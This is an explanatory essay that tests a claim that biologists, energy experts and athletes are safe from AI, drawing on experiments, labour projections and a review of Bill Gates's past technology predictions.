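The most testable version of the claim about biologists, that AI could not form new scientific hypotheses, was out of date within a year. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with a robotic laboratory in Boston, run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of machinery extracted from cells instead of inside living ones. The mixture has many interacting ingredients, so it is hard to improve by intuition.

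GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, and a computer check rejected any that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how much protein each mixture made. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote its hypotheses in a laboratory notebook and designed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 29,500 recipes.

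The best recipe made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 of the best earlier method. A litre of the mixture cost about 23 percent less and yielded 27 percent more protein. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes. Some had been critical to the earlier record, and GPT-5 proposed them before the researchers showed it the paper describing that record. These suggestions were hypotheses, reasoned guesses that an experiment could confirm or refute.

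People still chose the goal, bought and prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. After reading in GPT-5's notes that supposedly identical samples differed widely, Ginkgo's staff tested ingredients by hand and reformulated some so that the machines could dispense them accurately. Halfway through, the staff also improved the cell extract and the DNA. Smith and colleagues attribute a later jump in performance partly to those improvements, so GPT-5 doesn't deserve credit for the whole 40 percent.

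The result was unusually easy to check because the test protein glows green, and a machine can work out the yield from the brightness. Staff also tested promising recipes by hand in small tubes. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells of the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there. The record is the figure from the tubes, and the comparison uses the earlier team's published results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the experiment covered one protein and one production system, so the recipe may not work as well for others. However, OpenAI has released much more capable models since GPT-5.

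Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have automated some of the work of finding questions worth asking, which a sceptic might call the creative part of science, unlike the search for a cheaper recipe. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that their system identified questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the outcomes, with little human intervention. The researchers built it by adding language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot designed for drug discovery. Yeast is a favourable case because it grows quickly and biologists have studied it for more than a century. The results would be more convincing if other laboratories repeated them, since the system evaluates its own results.

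Experiments need exact instructions, which junior researchers and technicians often write. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system called ProtoPilot on 294 such tasks derived from 98 trusted laboratory protocols. ProtoPilot writes the protocol, turns it into code for laboratory machines and revises it when an experiment goes wrong. Laboratory specialists supplied the grading criteria. The researchers also ran real experiments and used DNA sequencing to confirm that ProtoPilot had made the right products.

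Much of a biologist's desk work is also exposed to AI. Biomni, a free AI agent from a Stanford-led team, can turn a plain-language request into an entire research workflow, as Ling (2026) reported in *Meet Biomni*.

### The laboratory bottleneck

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in biology partly because mathematical answers are easy to check. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that an AI system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions to a mathematical problem and test them almost at once. In biology, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. For example, a drug might kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in mice because their livers break it down too quickly.

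A research project might take 100 weeks, with 60 spent reading, planning, analysing and writing, and 40 in the laboratory. If AI can't speed up the laboratory work, the project will take at least 40 weeks however good the AI becomes, so it can go at most 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 times as fast. More generally, if laboratory work takes a share *L* of the time and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (*L* + (1 − *L*) ÷ *s*) times as fast.

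| What changes | Desk work (weeks) | Laboratory work (weeks) | Whole project (weeks) | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 time |
| AI makes desk work twice as fast | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1.4 times |
| AI makes desk work ten times as fast | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 times |
| AI does desk work instantly | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| AI does desk work instantly and robots work around the clock | 0 | 21 | 21 | 4.8 times |

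Doubling the speed of desk work saves 30 weeks, but going from ten times as fast to instant saves only six. Better AI models therefore help less and less unless the laboratory changes too.

The limit of 2.5 assumes that the project needs the same experiments as before. If AI's choice of experiments made half of them unnecessary, the laboratory work would shrink to 20 weeks and the limit would rise to five. But AI could also lengthen the queue for the laboratory by proposing hundreds of plausible ideas, more than anyone could test. Zitnik envisages scientists choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results.

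### What robots would change

Robots can shorten the laboratory work itself. In the last row of the table, 25 of the 40 weeks are hands-on work and 15 are spent waiting for cells to grow. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot that worked at the same speed without stopping would do the 25 weeks of work in about six. The cells would still take 15 weeks to grow, which would then be most of the project.

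Existing robotic laboratories are far from that limit. Each reaction in the Ginkgo experiment took about 20 hours, so six rounds would have taken about five days if the laboratory could have run every plate in a round at once, but the experiment took six months. Presumably most of that time went on running the plates in batches, obtaining ingredients and fixing problems, and better-equipped laboratories could cut much of it.

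Lab robots also need maintenance. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reported on laboratories where machines run experiments day and night, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. As the headline suggests, graduate students now fix the equipment remotely. People still do this work, but one student may be able to maintain machines that do as much pipetting as several technicians.

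The robots suit some kinds of biology much better than others. Ginkgo's laboratory moves small amounts of liquid between standard plates, which machines do well. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a laboratory's machines can work together smoothly but do only a few things. It also stresses that an automated laboratory needs reliable instruments, protocols and measurements as well as a language model. Plate-filling machines pose little threat to biologists who operate on mice or count frogs in a marsh.

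### Who pays for biology?

Faster research doesn't necessarily mean fewer researchers. If projects went 2.5 times as fast and biology's funders wanted 2.5 times as many results, the work would need as many researchers as before. But governments, charities and drug companies pay for most research, and their budgets don't automatically grow when experiments become easier.

A laboratory with a fixed budget could even shift money from people to materials. Suppose it has $1 million a year and spends $700,000 on seven researchers and $300,000 on supplies. AI and robots let it run three times as many experiments, each with a third less material. Supplies now cost $600,000, which leaves enough for only four researchers. According to OpenAI's account of the Ginkgo experiment, the cost of ingredients likewise becomes the limiting factor once robots run thousands of reactions in the time a human team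 would need for dozens.

Official forecasts are more encouraging. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in life, physical and social science to grow by 7.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, more than twice the 3.5 percent it expects for all jobs. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) attribute the growth mainly to demand for research and development, notably in biotechnology, manufacturing and AI. The group also includes chemists, psychologists and economists, so the figure is only a rough guide to biologists' prospects.

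It also doesn't show that AI will spare them. BLS expects nearly the same growth, 7.3 percent, in computer and mathematical occupations, which are among the most exposed to AI, according to AI companies' own data. The Bureau is generally cautious about adjusting its projections for new technology, doing so, for instance, when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. If AI began to replace scientists in 2029, a forecast from 2026 would probably miss it.

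Cuts in public spending can eliminate biologists' jobs even if AI does not. BLS expects federal employment, which includes many scientists, to fall by 3.4 percent over the decade. One way to tell these causes apart is to look at how much research gets done. When a government cuts a laboratory's budget, the number of experiments usually falls along with the number of staff. If AI were displacing biologists, laboratories would run as many experiments as before, or more, with fewer staff.

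Biology would look unsafe if laboratories with steady budgets produced more results with fewer people for several years. The first signs would probably be fewer openings for technicians and new PhDs, as with junior programmers. Another warning would be AI systems that regularly chose their own research questions and got answers that independent laboratories confirmed, because deciding what to investigate is the main task left to senior biologists. Both changes could happen before a student who starts a biology degree in 2026 finishes a doctorate.

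### What is an energy expert?

The press never defined "energy expert", so the phrase covers jobs with very different exposure to AI. The table below gives a rough judgement of five of them, from most to least exposed.

| Job | Work that suits AI | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Energy trader | Forecasting prices, placing bids | Setting limits on risk, answering for losses |
| Power engineer | Comparing designs, running simulations, drafting documents | Inspecting sites, approving the final design |
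| Grid operator | Predicting demand, spotting equipment that is about to fail | Handling rare emergencies, deciding whom to cut off in a shortage |
| Electrician | Diagnosing faults from readings, paperwork | Wiring buildings that all differ |
| Line worker | Planning routes and repairs | Climbing poles and repairing lines |

Complexity is a poor reason to expect people to keep the jobs at the top of the table. Supply and demand on a power grid must match every second, which is too fast for anyone to manage by hand, so grid companies have relied on automatic controls for decades. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars make the grid more complex, which increases the need for software.

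In electricity trading, for example, software can watch prices all day and decide when to charge hundreds of batteries and when to sell their power. During the European heatwaves of June 2026, the gap between the lowest midday price and the highest evening price reached $600 per megawatt hour in several markets, according to *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), an analysis by the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA). The owner of a battery that stores 100 megawatt hours could have earned up to $60,000 in a day, before losses and fees, by charging it at midday and selling the power in the evening.

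The IEA's 2026 update on AI, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that AI also monitors grids and transformers to prevent failures and helps companies make better use of existing lines, which can reduce the need for long and costly expansions. It allows more automation in industrial design as well. An engineer planning a solar farm might have AI compare thousands of layouts overnight, but would still have to find out whether the site floods and persuade the neighbours to accept the project.

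Power companies have been slow to take up these tools. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Scattered data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity also held them back. This delay protects some engineers and analysts for now. But a company can hire people with the missing skills or buy the software from a supplier, so the protection could disappear much sooner than the need for people to climb poles.

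### Electricity demand and hiring

The best argument that energy jobs are safe is the growing demand for electricity. The IEA forecasts that the world's electricity use will grow by 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, up from 3 percent in 2025. That would take it from 28,600 terawatt hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027. People have to build and maintain the power stations, lines and substations that supply the extra electricity.

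Some of the demand for electricity comes from AI. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. If that growth is even, they would add about 186 terawatt hours between 2025 and 2027. Total demand should rise by 2,100 terawatt hours over the same period, so data centres would account for about 9 percent of the increase. Industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and other appliances account for most of the rest. AI matters more in the United States, where data centres are one of the main causes of growth.

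This demand has already created many jobs. *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025), the IEA's summary of its latest energy jobs report, put energy employment at 76 million people worldwide in 2024, over 5 million more than in 2019. Energy jobs grew by 2.2 percent in 2024, nearly twice as fast as total employment, though the IEA expected growth to slow to 1.3 percent in 2025. The electricity industry accounted for three-quarters of the recent increase.

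Employers are particularly short of electricians, pipefitters, line workers, plant operators and nuclear engineers. These and other applied technical jobs make up more than half of the energy workforce, so most energy workers are closer to the bottom of the table of five jobs than to the top. The manual trades have a stronger claim to being safe than the scientists and analysts readers probably pictured when news reports said "experts".

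In the United States, BLS expects utilities to grow faster than any other major sector between 2025 and 2035, by 9.8 percent. It attributes nearly all of this growth to rising demand for electricity, including from AI. It also expects 36.5 percent more solar panel installers and 29.5 percent more wind turbine technicians, but these occupations are small and together should gain fewer than 15,000 jobs. The utilities sector should gain 58,800, about 1 percent of the jobs BLS expects the whole economy to add, while healthcare and social assistance should add over 2.2 million. Energy may be a good choice for somebody who wants to work in it, but it couldn't absorb many of the people who lose office jobs to AI.

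### Demand, policy and retirement

Rising employment can hide the effect of automation. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, another IEA analysis, forecasts that American electricity use will grow by close to 2 percent a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. If that pace continued until 2035, electricity use would rise by about 22 percent, while BLS expects only 9.8 percent more jobs in utilities. Each worker would then supply about 11 percent more electricity. The comparison is rough, because utilities also include gas and water companies, but it suggests that job growth depends heavily on demand. If electricity use grew by only 1 percent a year and output per worker still rose by 11 percent, utilities would add no jobs.

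Governments and wars affect that demand more than AI does. Evans (2026) reported in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief on the International Energy Agency's latest World Energy Outlook, that the crisis over the Strait of Hormuz has led many countries to treat electrification as a matter of security. That should create work for electricians and grid engineers. The same crisis could also bring a steeper decline in oil and gas, in which case petroleum engineers, who are energy experts too, could lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

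Retirement makes AI's effect even harder to see. In rich countries, the energy industry has 2.4 workers close to retirement for every new one under 25. A power company with 24 workers about to retire and ten young recruits could use AI instead of replacing the other 14, which would reduce the number of jobs without any layoffs. For now, most employers seem to want to replace the people who leave. In an IEA survey of about 700 energy companies, unions and training institutions, more than half reported critical hiring difficulties. The agency estimates that the number of newly qualified workers would have to rise by 40 percent to keep the shortage from getting worse by 2030.

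If those worker shortages ended while companies kept building at the same pace, and the number of trainees hadn't risen, machines would probably be doing some of the work. The change would appear first in control rooms and on trading desks, perhaps when regulators let software run part of a grid with nobody on duty. Electricians' and line workers' jobs would be at risk once robots could work in cramped buildings and on damaged lines for less than a crew costs.

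## Are professional athletes safe?

Professional athletes are the most likely of the four to be safe from AI. Spectators pay to watch people compete, so a machine that plays better doesn't replace them. But the United States has only about 19,000 jobs for athletes, and the same protection is weaker for most musicians, actors and carers.

### Why a better machine is no substitute

Cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century without hurting ticket sales, because spectators want to see what a human body can do and who will win.

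Gates's baseball remark is therefore a claim about demand, which depends on fans' incomes as well as their tastes. If AI put a large part of a city out of work, the local baseball club would sell fewer season tickets and have less to spend on players, even if robots never replaced any of them.

### Chess after the computers won

Chess has been a test of this idea since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A free program on a phone can now beat any grandmaster.

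People still compete for the world chess title. Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026) announced that Gukesh Dommaraju, the Indian champion, would begin defending it against Javokhir Sindarov in Switzerland on 24 November. According to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026), the official broadcast uses AI to predict moves and estimate each player's chance of winning, while three human experts commentate. The estimates let viewers follow the match even if they couldn't otherwise tell who was ahead.

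Chess can still make a few people rich. BB.LV's *How much did Magnus Carlsen earn* (2026) puts the former champion's prize money at $1,455,276 in 2025 and $12.2 million over his career, the most of any player. He was six when Deep Blue won. Firstpost reported that 26 players won more than $100,000 in 2025, up from the 17 that The Bridge had counted for 2024. But prize money doesn't only reflect what spectators will pay. Carlsen's largest prize of 2025, $250,000, came from the Esports World Cup in Riyadh, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs.

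The world chess championship pays less than it used to. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, and Gukesh and Ding Liren for $2.5 million in 2024, which is about a third as much after inflation. Prize money has grown at other events. FIDE (2025), the international chess federation, raised the prize fund of its Grand Swiss tournament to a record $855,000. The website Chess.com now offers $10,000 a week in its online event for titled players, according to *Titled Tuesday Now Bigger Than Ever With $10,000 In Prizes Every Week*.

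Well-known grandmasters outside the top group win far less. Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, once ranked second in the world, won $38,639 in 2025, and Teimour Radjabov won $6,275. These figures, from Idman.Biz's *Chess.com ranks top prize money earners in chess history* (2026), cover only tournaments with prize funds above $10,000 and exclude income from coaching, streaming and playing for clubs. Even so, the public's loyalty to human chess supports only a small number of good incomes, as it probably did before computers surpassed human players.

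Audiences are harder to compare over time. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, but that figure counts people who signed up to play, not viewers. Chess programs have their own championships, with far stronger play than any human match, but these have never drawn comparable crowds or prize money.

Computers have harmed chess mainly by making it easy to cheat. A player can glance at a phone and get better advice than any human could give. In 2019 officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet, and FIDE later banned him for six years. Suspicion of cheating also harms the game, even without proof. Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in 2022 after losing to Hans Niemann, and then accused Niemann of cheating more than he had admitted. Niemann had confessed to cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating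 at the board, and nobody has shown that he did.

The *Chess.com Official 2025 Event Rulebook* describes "Fair Play" video calls with cameras on the players. This monitoring costs money and can't catch everyone, but organisers have little choice. Human play is the one thing a computer couldn't offer viewers, and the game loses it if they stop believing that the moves are the player's own.

### Robots in sport

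Robots have become much better at running. The winner of Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025 took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later a robot built by the Chinese electronics company Honor finished in about 50 minutes, roughly seven minutes faster than the human world record.

In table tennis, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people in 2024 but lost to every advanced player it played. By 2026 Sony's robot Ace had beaten some elite players. Robots were much worse at football in August 2025, when they moved slowly, ran into each other and fell in heaps at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing.

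People paid 128 to 580 yuan (about $18 to $81) a ticket to watch the robots. The appeal was probably partly in watching them fall over and partly in seeing how far the engineers had got. Robot sport could grow into a separate business, as motor racing did, without taking spectators away from human athletes. It would threaten those athletes if fans began to spend their limited time for sport on robots instead. This seems unlikely, since chess fans have had nearly thirty years to switch to watching computers and haven't done so.

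### Umpires, line judges and scouts

Baseball fans want to watch human pitchers, but few want umpires to get balls and strikes wrong. In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced a camera system that tracks the ball. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and the camera system then decides whether it stands. Each team starts the game with two challenges. Umpires have kept their jobs under this arrangement.

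Tennis has gone further. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced about 300 line judges with an electronic system and kept around 80 of them as match assistants. The French Open's organisers could have bought the same technology, but they preferred to keep human judges that year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Umpires, Referees, and Other Sports Officials* lists 19,300 jobs for sports officials in the United States in 2024 and projects 6 percent growth by 2034. Officials at the top level could lose jobs even if that forecast is right, because most officials probably work at school and amateur games, where tracking cameras would cost far more than a referee.

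The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Careers in Sports* put the number of coaches and scouts at 307,100 in 2023, about twelve times the number of athletes. Spectators don't pay to watch scouts work, so a club would have little reason to keep one if software picked better players for less. A coach who has to persuade a tired swimmer to do another ten lengths may be harder to replace.

### How few jobs this covers

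The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Athletes and Sports Competitors* counted 19,100 jobs for athletes in the United States in 2024. The bureau put total American employment at 170.3 million in 2025, so about one job in 8,900 belongs to a professional athlete.

Strong demand for sport doesn't create many more jobs for athletes. If twice as many people want to watch a basketball team, the club can raise its ticket prices or sell the television rights for more, but it still puts five players on the court. The extra money mostly raises the pay of existing players. New teams would create jobs, but the Bureau notes that leagues rarely expand because adding teams is costly and risky. It expects only 1,000 more jobs for athletes by 2034.

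Athletes also lose their jobs for many reasons unrelated to AI. They have one of the highest rates of injury and illness of any occupation, and their careers are often short. The Bureau expects about 2,100 openings a year, only about 100 of them from growth. If the other 2,000 replace people who leave, the average athlete stays for nine or ten years. Median pay was $62,360 in May 2024, above the $49,500 for all workers, but the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $24,960. A teenager who trained for professional sport to escape AI would be trading a risk of displacement in another career for a very high chance of never becoming a professional athlete.

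### Will people pay more for human work?

Many more jobs would be safe if customers preferred human work in general. They often say they do. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human, but they could say this without having to pay anything.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference with real money. Participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. They could give it instructions three times for each game, trying out the result in between. The AI also designed games on its own from a single prompt, with no chance to test or revise them. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. The computer drew a random price, and buyers paid it only if it was below their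 maximum, so they had no reason to overstate or understate what the game was worth to them.

In the first of three studies, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for games designed by the AI and 37 cents for games designed by people. The AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals from creative industries, including game developers and graphic designers, though by a smaller margin. These professionals had expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's. If other creative workers are as confident, many won't retrain until they have lost work.

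Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, they paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Buyers also couldn't tell on their own which games the AI had designed. On average, they put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59.3 percent for the AI's games and 58.2 percent for people's.

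This is bad news for game designers, but it is much weaker evidence about athletes. The buyers spent a few cents to play a stranger's game for a minute. They also couldn't choose a game made without AI, because an AI wrote the code for all of them. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, and are less sure about markets with superstars, such as music and books. They also acknowledge that buyers might value human work more if they knew the person who made it. Baseball fans may have followed a player since his first season, while the buyers in the experiment had no such connection to the designers.

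Labels have had more effect in studies of art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less, and found it less beautiful and valuable, when told that AI had made it. Labels had a similar effect on how people judged music. Most of these experiments measured ratings, which may not predict what people would buy.

Without a label, people apply the preference to whatever they believe a human made. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and judged which were human work. The median respondent got 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. People judged their own favourite to be human work 76.6 percent of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human work 54.6 percent of the time. The data can't show whether people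 liked a picture more because they thought a person had made it, or decided that a person had made it because they liked it.

Even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and many of them thought a human had made it. A seller who hid the use of AI could therefore charge such customers the extra they meant to pay an artist. The preference for human art protects artists only if buyers can reliably find out who made the work.

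### Musicians, actors, carers and clergy

Concertgoers can see the singer, much as baseball fans can see the pitcher. They may also have loved her songs for years and want to be in the same room as her. A café owner who needs quiet piano music for the afternoon has neither reason to insist on a human, so AI threatens musicians who write jingles and background tracks more than those who fill halls. It also threatens some actors more than others. Theatre audiences come to watch people on a stage, but a film studio may be willing to generate the crowd behind the star with AI, and few viewers would notice.

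Official forecasts are consistent with this split, although they are too broad to prove it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by 5.7 percent between 2025 and 2035 in the arts, entertainment and recreation industry, which includes many live venues, but by only 1.5 percent in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reported that the Bureau thinks generative AI may limit demand for some of those jobs. Exposure scores could understate the danger to actors and illustrators, because most measures in the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* leave out image and video generation.

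People who want a human carer often don't pay for one themselves. An old woman in a nursing home may badly want a person to help her dress, but if a robot could do it for half the price, the family, insurer or government paying the bill might choose the robot. She might also prefer the robot herself, since some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them wash. Gates would reserve some care for humans but doubts that human contact will protect health workers in general.

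BLS expects healthcare support jobs to grow by 13.3 percent by 2035, faster than any other major occupational group. Services for the elderly and people with disabilities should add 625,400 jobs, more than thirty times the number of professional athletes. BLS attributes this growth to an ageing population and more demand for care at home, which could keep carers employed for years even if patients had no preference for human carers.

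Catholic doctrine gives priests a protection that the market doesn't. Only an ordained priest can say Mass or hear confession, so a parish can't replace him with software, however well it preaches. Other religious work has no such rule. In June 2023 more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in Fürth, Germany, that ChatGPT had largely written and computer-generated figures led from a screen. Many presumably came out of curiosity. A congregation that wants somebody to sit with the dying will still need a pastor, but a church short of money could share one pastor among several parishes and use AI to write the sermons.

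## How good is Gates's record as a forecaster?

Gates has often predicted the direction of technology correctly but misjudged the timing. When he set deadlines for products that Microsoft hoped to sell, they were mostly too early, while his forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. The seven failed predictions that Tom's Guide listed in its story about the four safe jobs are weak evidence about his judgment, because only four of them match a known statement with a deadline.

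### The seven predictions

| Subject | What Gates said | Deadline | Kind of statement | Verdict of Tom's Guide | Fairer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | It "will be solved" | January 2006 | Forecast, with a pitch for Microsoft's remedies | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tablets | They will be the most popular PCs sold in America | November 2006 | Sales pitch containing a forecast | Right idea, wrong product | Wrong |
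| Windows phones | The article cites no forecast | None | Company strategy | Wrong | Nothing to score |
| Passwords | Companies can and should stop using them | About 2010 | Sales pitch containing a forecast | Right, but wrong timeline | Wrong |
| Speech recognition | It will be a standard way to use a computer | 2007, then many others | Forecast and company bet | Too early | Too early |
| Paperless office | It is a "dream" that Microsoft can help with | None | Sales pitch | Partly right | Nothing to score |
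| The PC | It will stay at the heart of computing, joined by phones and other devices | None | Company strategy | Wrong | Half right |

Gates made the spam forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2004. According to CBS News' *Gates*, he thought the best remedy would be to charge the sender. People would set a fee for email from strangers and collect it only if the message was junk, so a long-lost cousin would pay nothing, while a company sending a million advertisements could lose a lot of money.

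Two years later hardly anyone had adopted the idea. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported that spam made up 68 percent of e-mail in 2005, down from 77 percent in 2004. One analyst still thought Gates had been right, because filters had made spam manageable. A Microsoft spokesman had defined success similarly in 2004, when he told Datamation in *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* that spam would fall to "a very manageable level".

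Even by that standard, the success didn't last. Gates had cited early reports that Microsoft's filter blocked as much as 95 percent of spam. In 2005, when 68 of every 100 messages were spam, such a filter would have let through about three of them, along with the 32 real messages. Microsoft later put spam at 97 percent of all e-mail, as the security consultant Graham Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. At that rate, the same filter would have delivered about five spam messages for every three real ones.

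The tablet forecast was more precise. Showing prototypes at a trade fair in November 2001, Gates predicted that within five years the tablet would be "the most popular form of PC sold in America", according to Microsoft's *Gates Showcases Tablet PC, Xbox at COMDEX* (2001). Those machines never became popular with consumers. Tablets became popular only in 2010, when Apple sold millions of iPads, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Does Microsoft have an iPad-killing tablet in the works?* (2010). The verdict "Right idea. Wrong product" is therefore too generous, because Gates's forecast specified the product, the country and the date.

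Gates missed more deadlines on speech recognition than on anything else in the list. Elon University's database of old predictions quotes his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, where he expected computers to decipher any sentence within ten years. In October 1997 he predicted that "perfected" speech recognition would become a standard part of the interface within another ten years, according to Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008). *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (Tilkov, 2005) reproduces blogger Matthew Thomas's summary of Gates's statements from 1997 onwards, which lists 18 target dates between 2001 and 2015.

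In February 2008 Gates joked to students at Carnegie Mellon University that computer scientists had missed the date by only "a couple of decades or so". But in the same talk (Gates 2008, *College Tour*), he predicted that within five years people would do more searches by voice than by keyboard. In 2013 people still typed most searches. In the 1997 passage he expected people to use speech alongside the keyboard and mouse, although Techdirt's headline suggests he was predicting the end of the keyboard.

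Gates predicted the death of the password in 2004 but set no deadline, according to ZDNet's *Gates predicts death of the password*. At a security conference in February 2006, he argued that companies "should" and "can" move away from passwords over three or four years (Gates, 2006, *Microsoft's Security Vision and Strategy*). He was promoting smart cards, and Microsoft released a trial version of its software for issuing them the same day. "Can" is weaker than "will", but if his 2006 statement was a forecast, it failed. De la Garza (2019), in *Passwords Are Dead… Again*, an article for an investment firm, reported that people were using passwords more than ever. Many people now log in with a fingerprint or a passkey, a digital key stored on their own device, but passwords have not disappeared as of 2026.

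The other three entries are harder to score. Tom's Guide describes Microsoft's long, failed effort to sell Windows phones, but it quotes no prediction by Gates that they would succeed. He did make a forecast about phones in general. In his 2008 talk, he said about two billion would be able to run software applications within three or four years. About a billion smartphones were in use by late 2012. Many simpler phones could run small programs too, so whether he was right depends on which phones you count.

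The article also gives no source for the paperless office prediction. In *Fellow shareholders*, Microsoft's 1999 letter to shareholders, Gates wrote of "the dream of a paperless office" while praising a technology that made text easier to read on screen. This was advertising, and he didn't say when the dream would come true or how much paper would remain.

In the same letter, Gates wrote that the PC would "undoubtedly remain at the heart of computing", but added that handheld computers and phones connected to the internet would join it. In 1993 he had called it a mistake to think of new machines simply as improved PCs, according to another entry in Elon University's database. He was wrong about many homes, where the phone has taken over, but the PC is still the main machine in offices, where people write long documents and work with spreadsheets.

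### "640K ought to be enough"

Gates probably never made the most famous bad forecast credited to him, that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. He supposedly said it in 1981, when 640K was the amount that programs could use on the first IBM PC. A cheap laptop now has more than ten thousand times as much.

In February 2025 Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, asked Gates whether he had said it. "No, I never did," Gates replied, according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). He explained that the PC's processor used 20-bit addresses, which limited memory to one megabyte (2^20 bytes). IBM set aside part of that for the screen and other hardware, which left 640K for programs. Gates recalled that Microsoft had wanted a 32-bit processor, which could have handled about 4,000 times as much memory, but Motorola couldn't deliver one in time.

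His denial doesn't prove that he never said it, since he has every reason to disown the line, but nobody has produced a recording or transcript of it. The nearest thing is a 1989 talk at the University of Waterloo, where he admitted that he had expected 640K of memory to last about ten years and that people ran short after about six. He was wrong about the timing, but that is a much less foolish mistake than the one attributed to him.

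Like the 640K line, the list of four safe jobs has a doubtful origin. It makes Gates seem far more certain about AI than he was, while the 640K line makes him seem to have underestimated computers.

### The successes

Tom's Guide credits Gates with predicting digital assistants, online payments and remote work long before they were common. *The Road Ahead* supports all three claims. GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025) quotes him describing a software "agent" that would remember what its user had done and learn to help. He also wrote that companies "might" need fewer offices. His "wallet PC", a pocket computer with a camera, maps and games, was close to a smartphone. According to the passage on digital money in Elon University's database, it would also have let a parent send a child five dollars.

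These ideas were good, but most of them had no date. Remote work became normal for many office workers only when Covid closed their offices 25 years later. The first edition also had a serious gap in its coverage of the internet. Gates's co-author Peter Rinearson recalled that the word "internet" appeared there only a couple of times, and that Gates instead expected an "information highway" with Microsoft's own network as the way in. They added 20,000 words for the paperback a year later, so what the book says about the internet depends on the edition.

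Another popular list of Gates's predictions comes from his 1999 book, *Business @ the Speed of Thought*. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 15 predictions Bill Gates made in 1999* (2017) includes advertising based on what you tend to buy and websites where fans discuss a match as they watch it, both of which now exist. Business Insider's *Bill Gates made these 15 predictions in 1999* traced the list to the blog of a business student, Markus Kirjonen, who was struck by how "eerily prescient" the forecasts were. Because the predictions were picked for having come true, the list can't show how often Gates's forecasts are right.

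In a 2015 TED talk, Gates argued that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war, and that the world wasn't ready. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths from the Covid pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Gates deserves credit for ranking the dangers correctly and for urging governments to prepare. But he didn't say when a pandemic would come or how likely one was, and many epidemiologists had already given the same warning.

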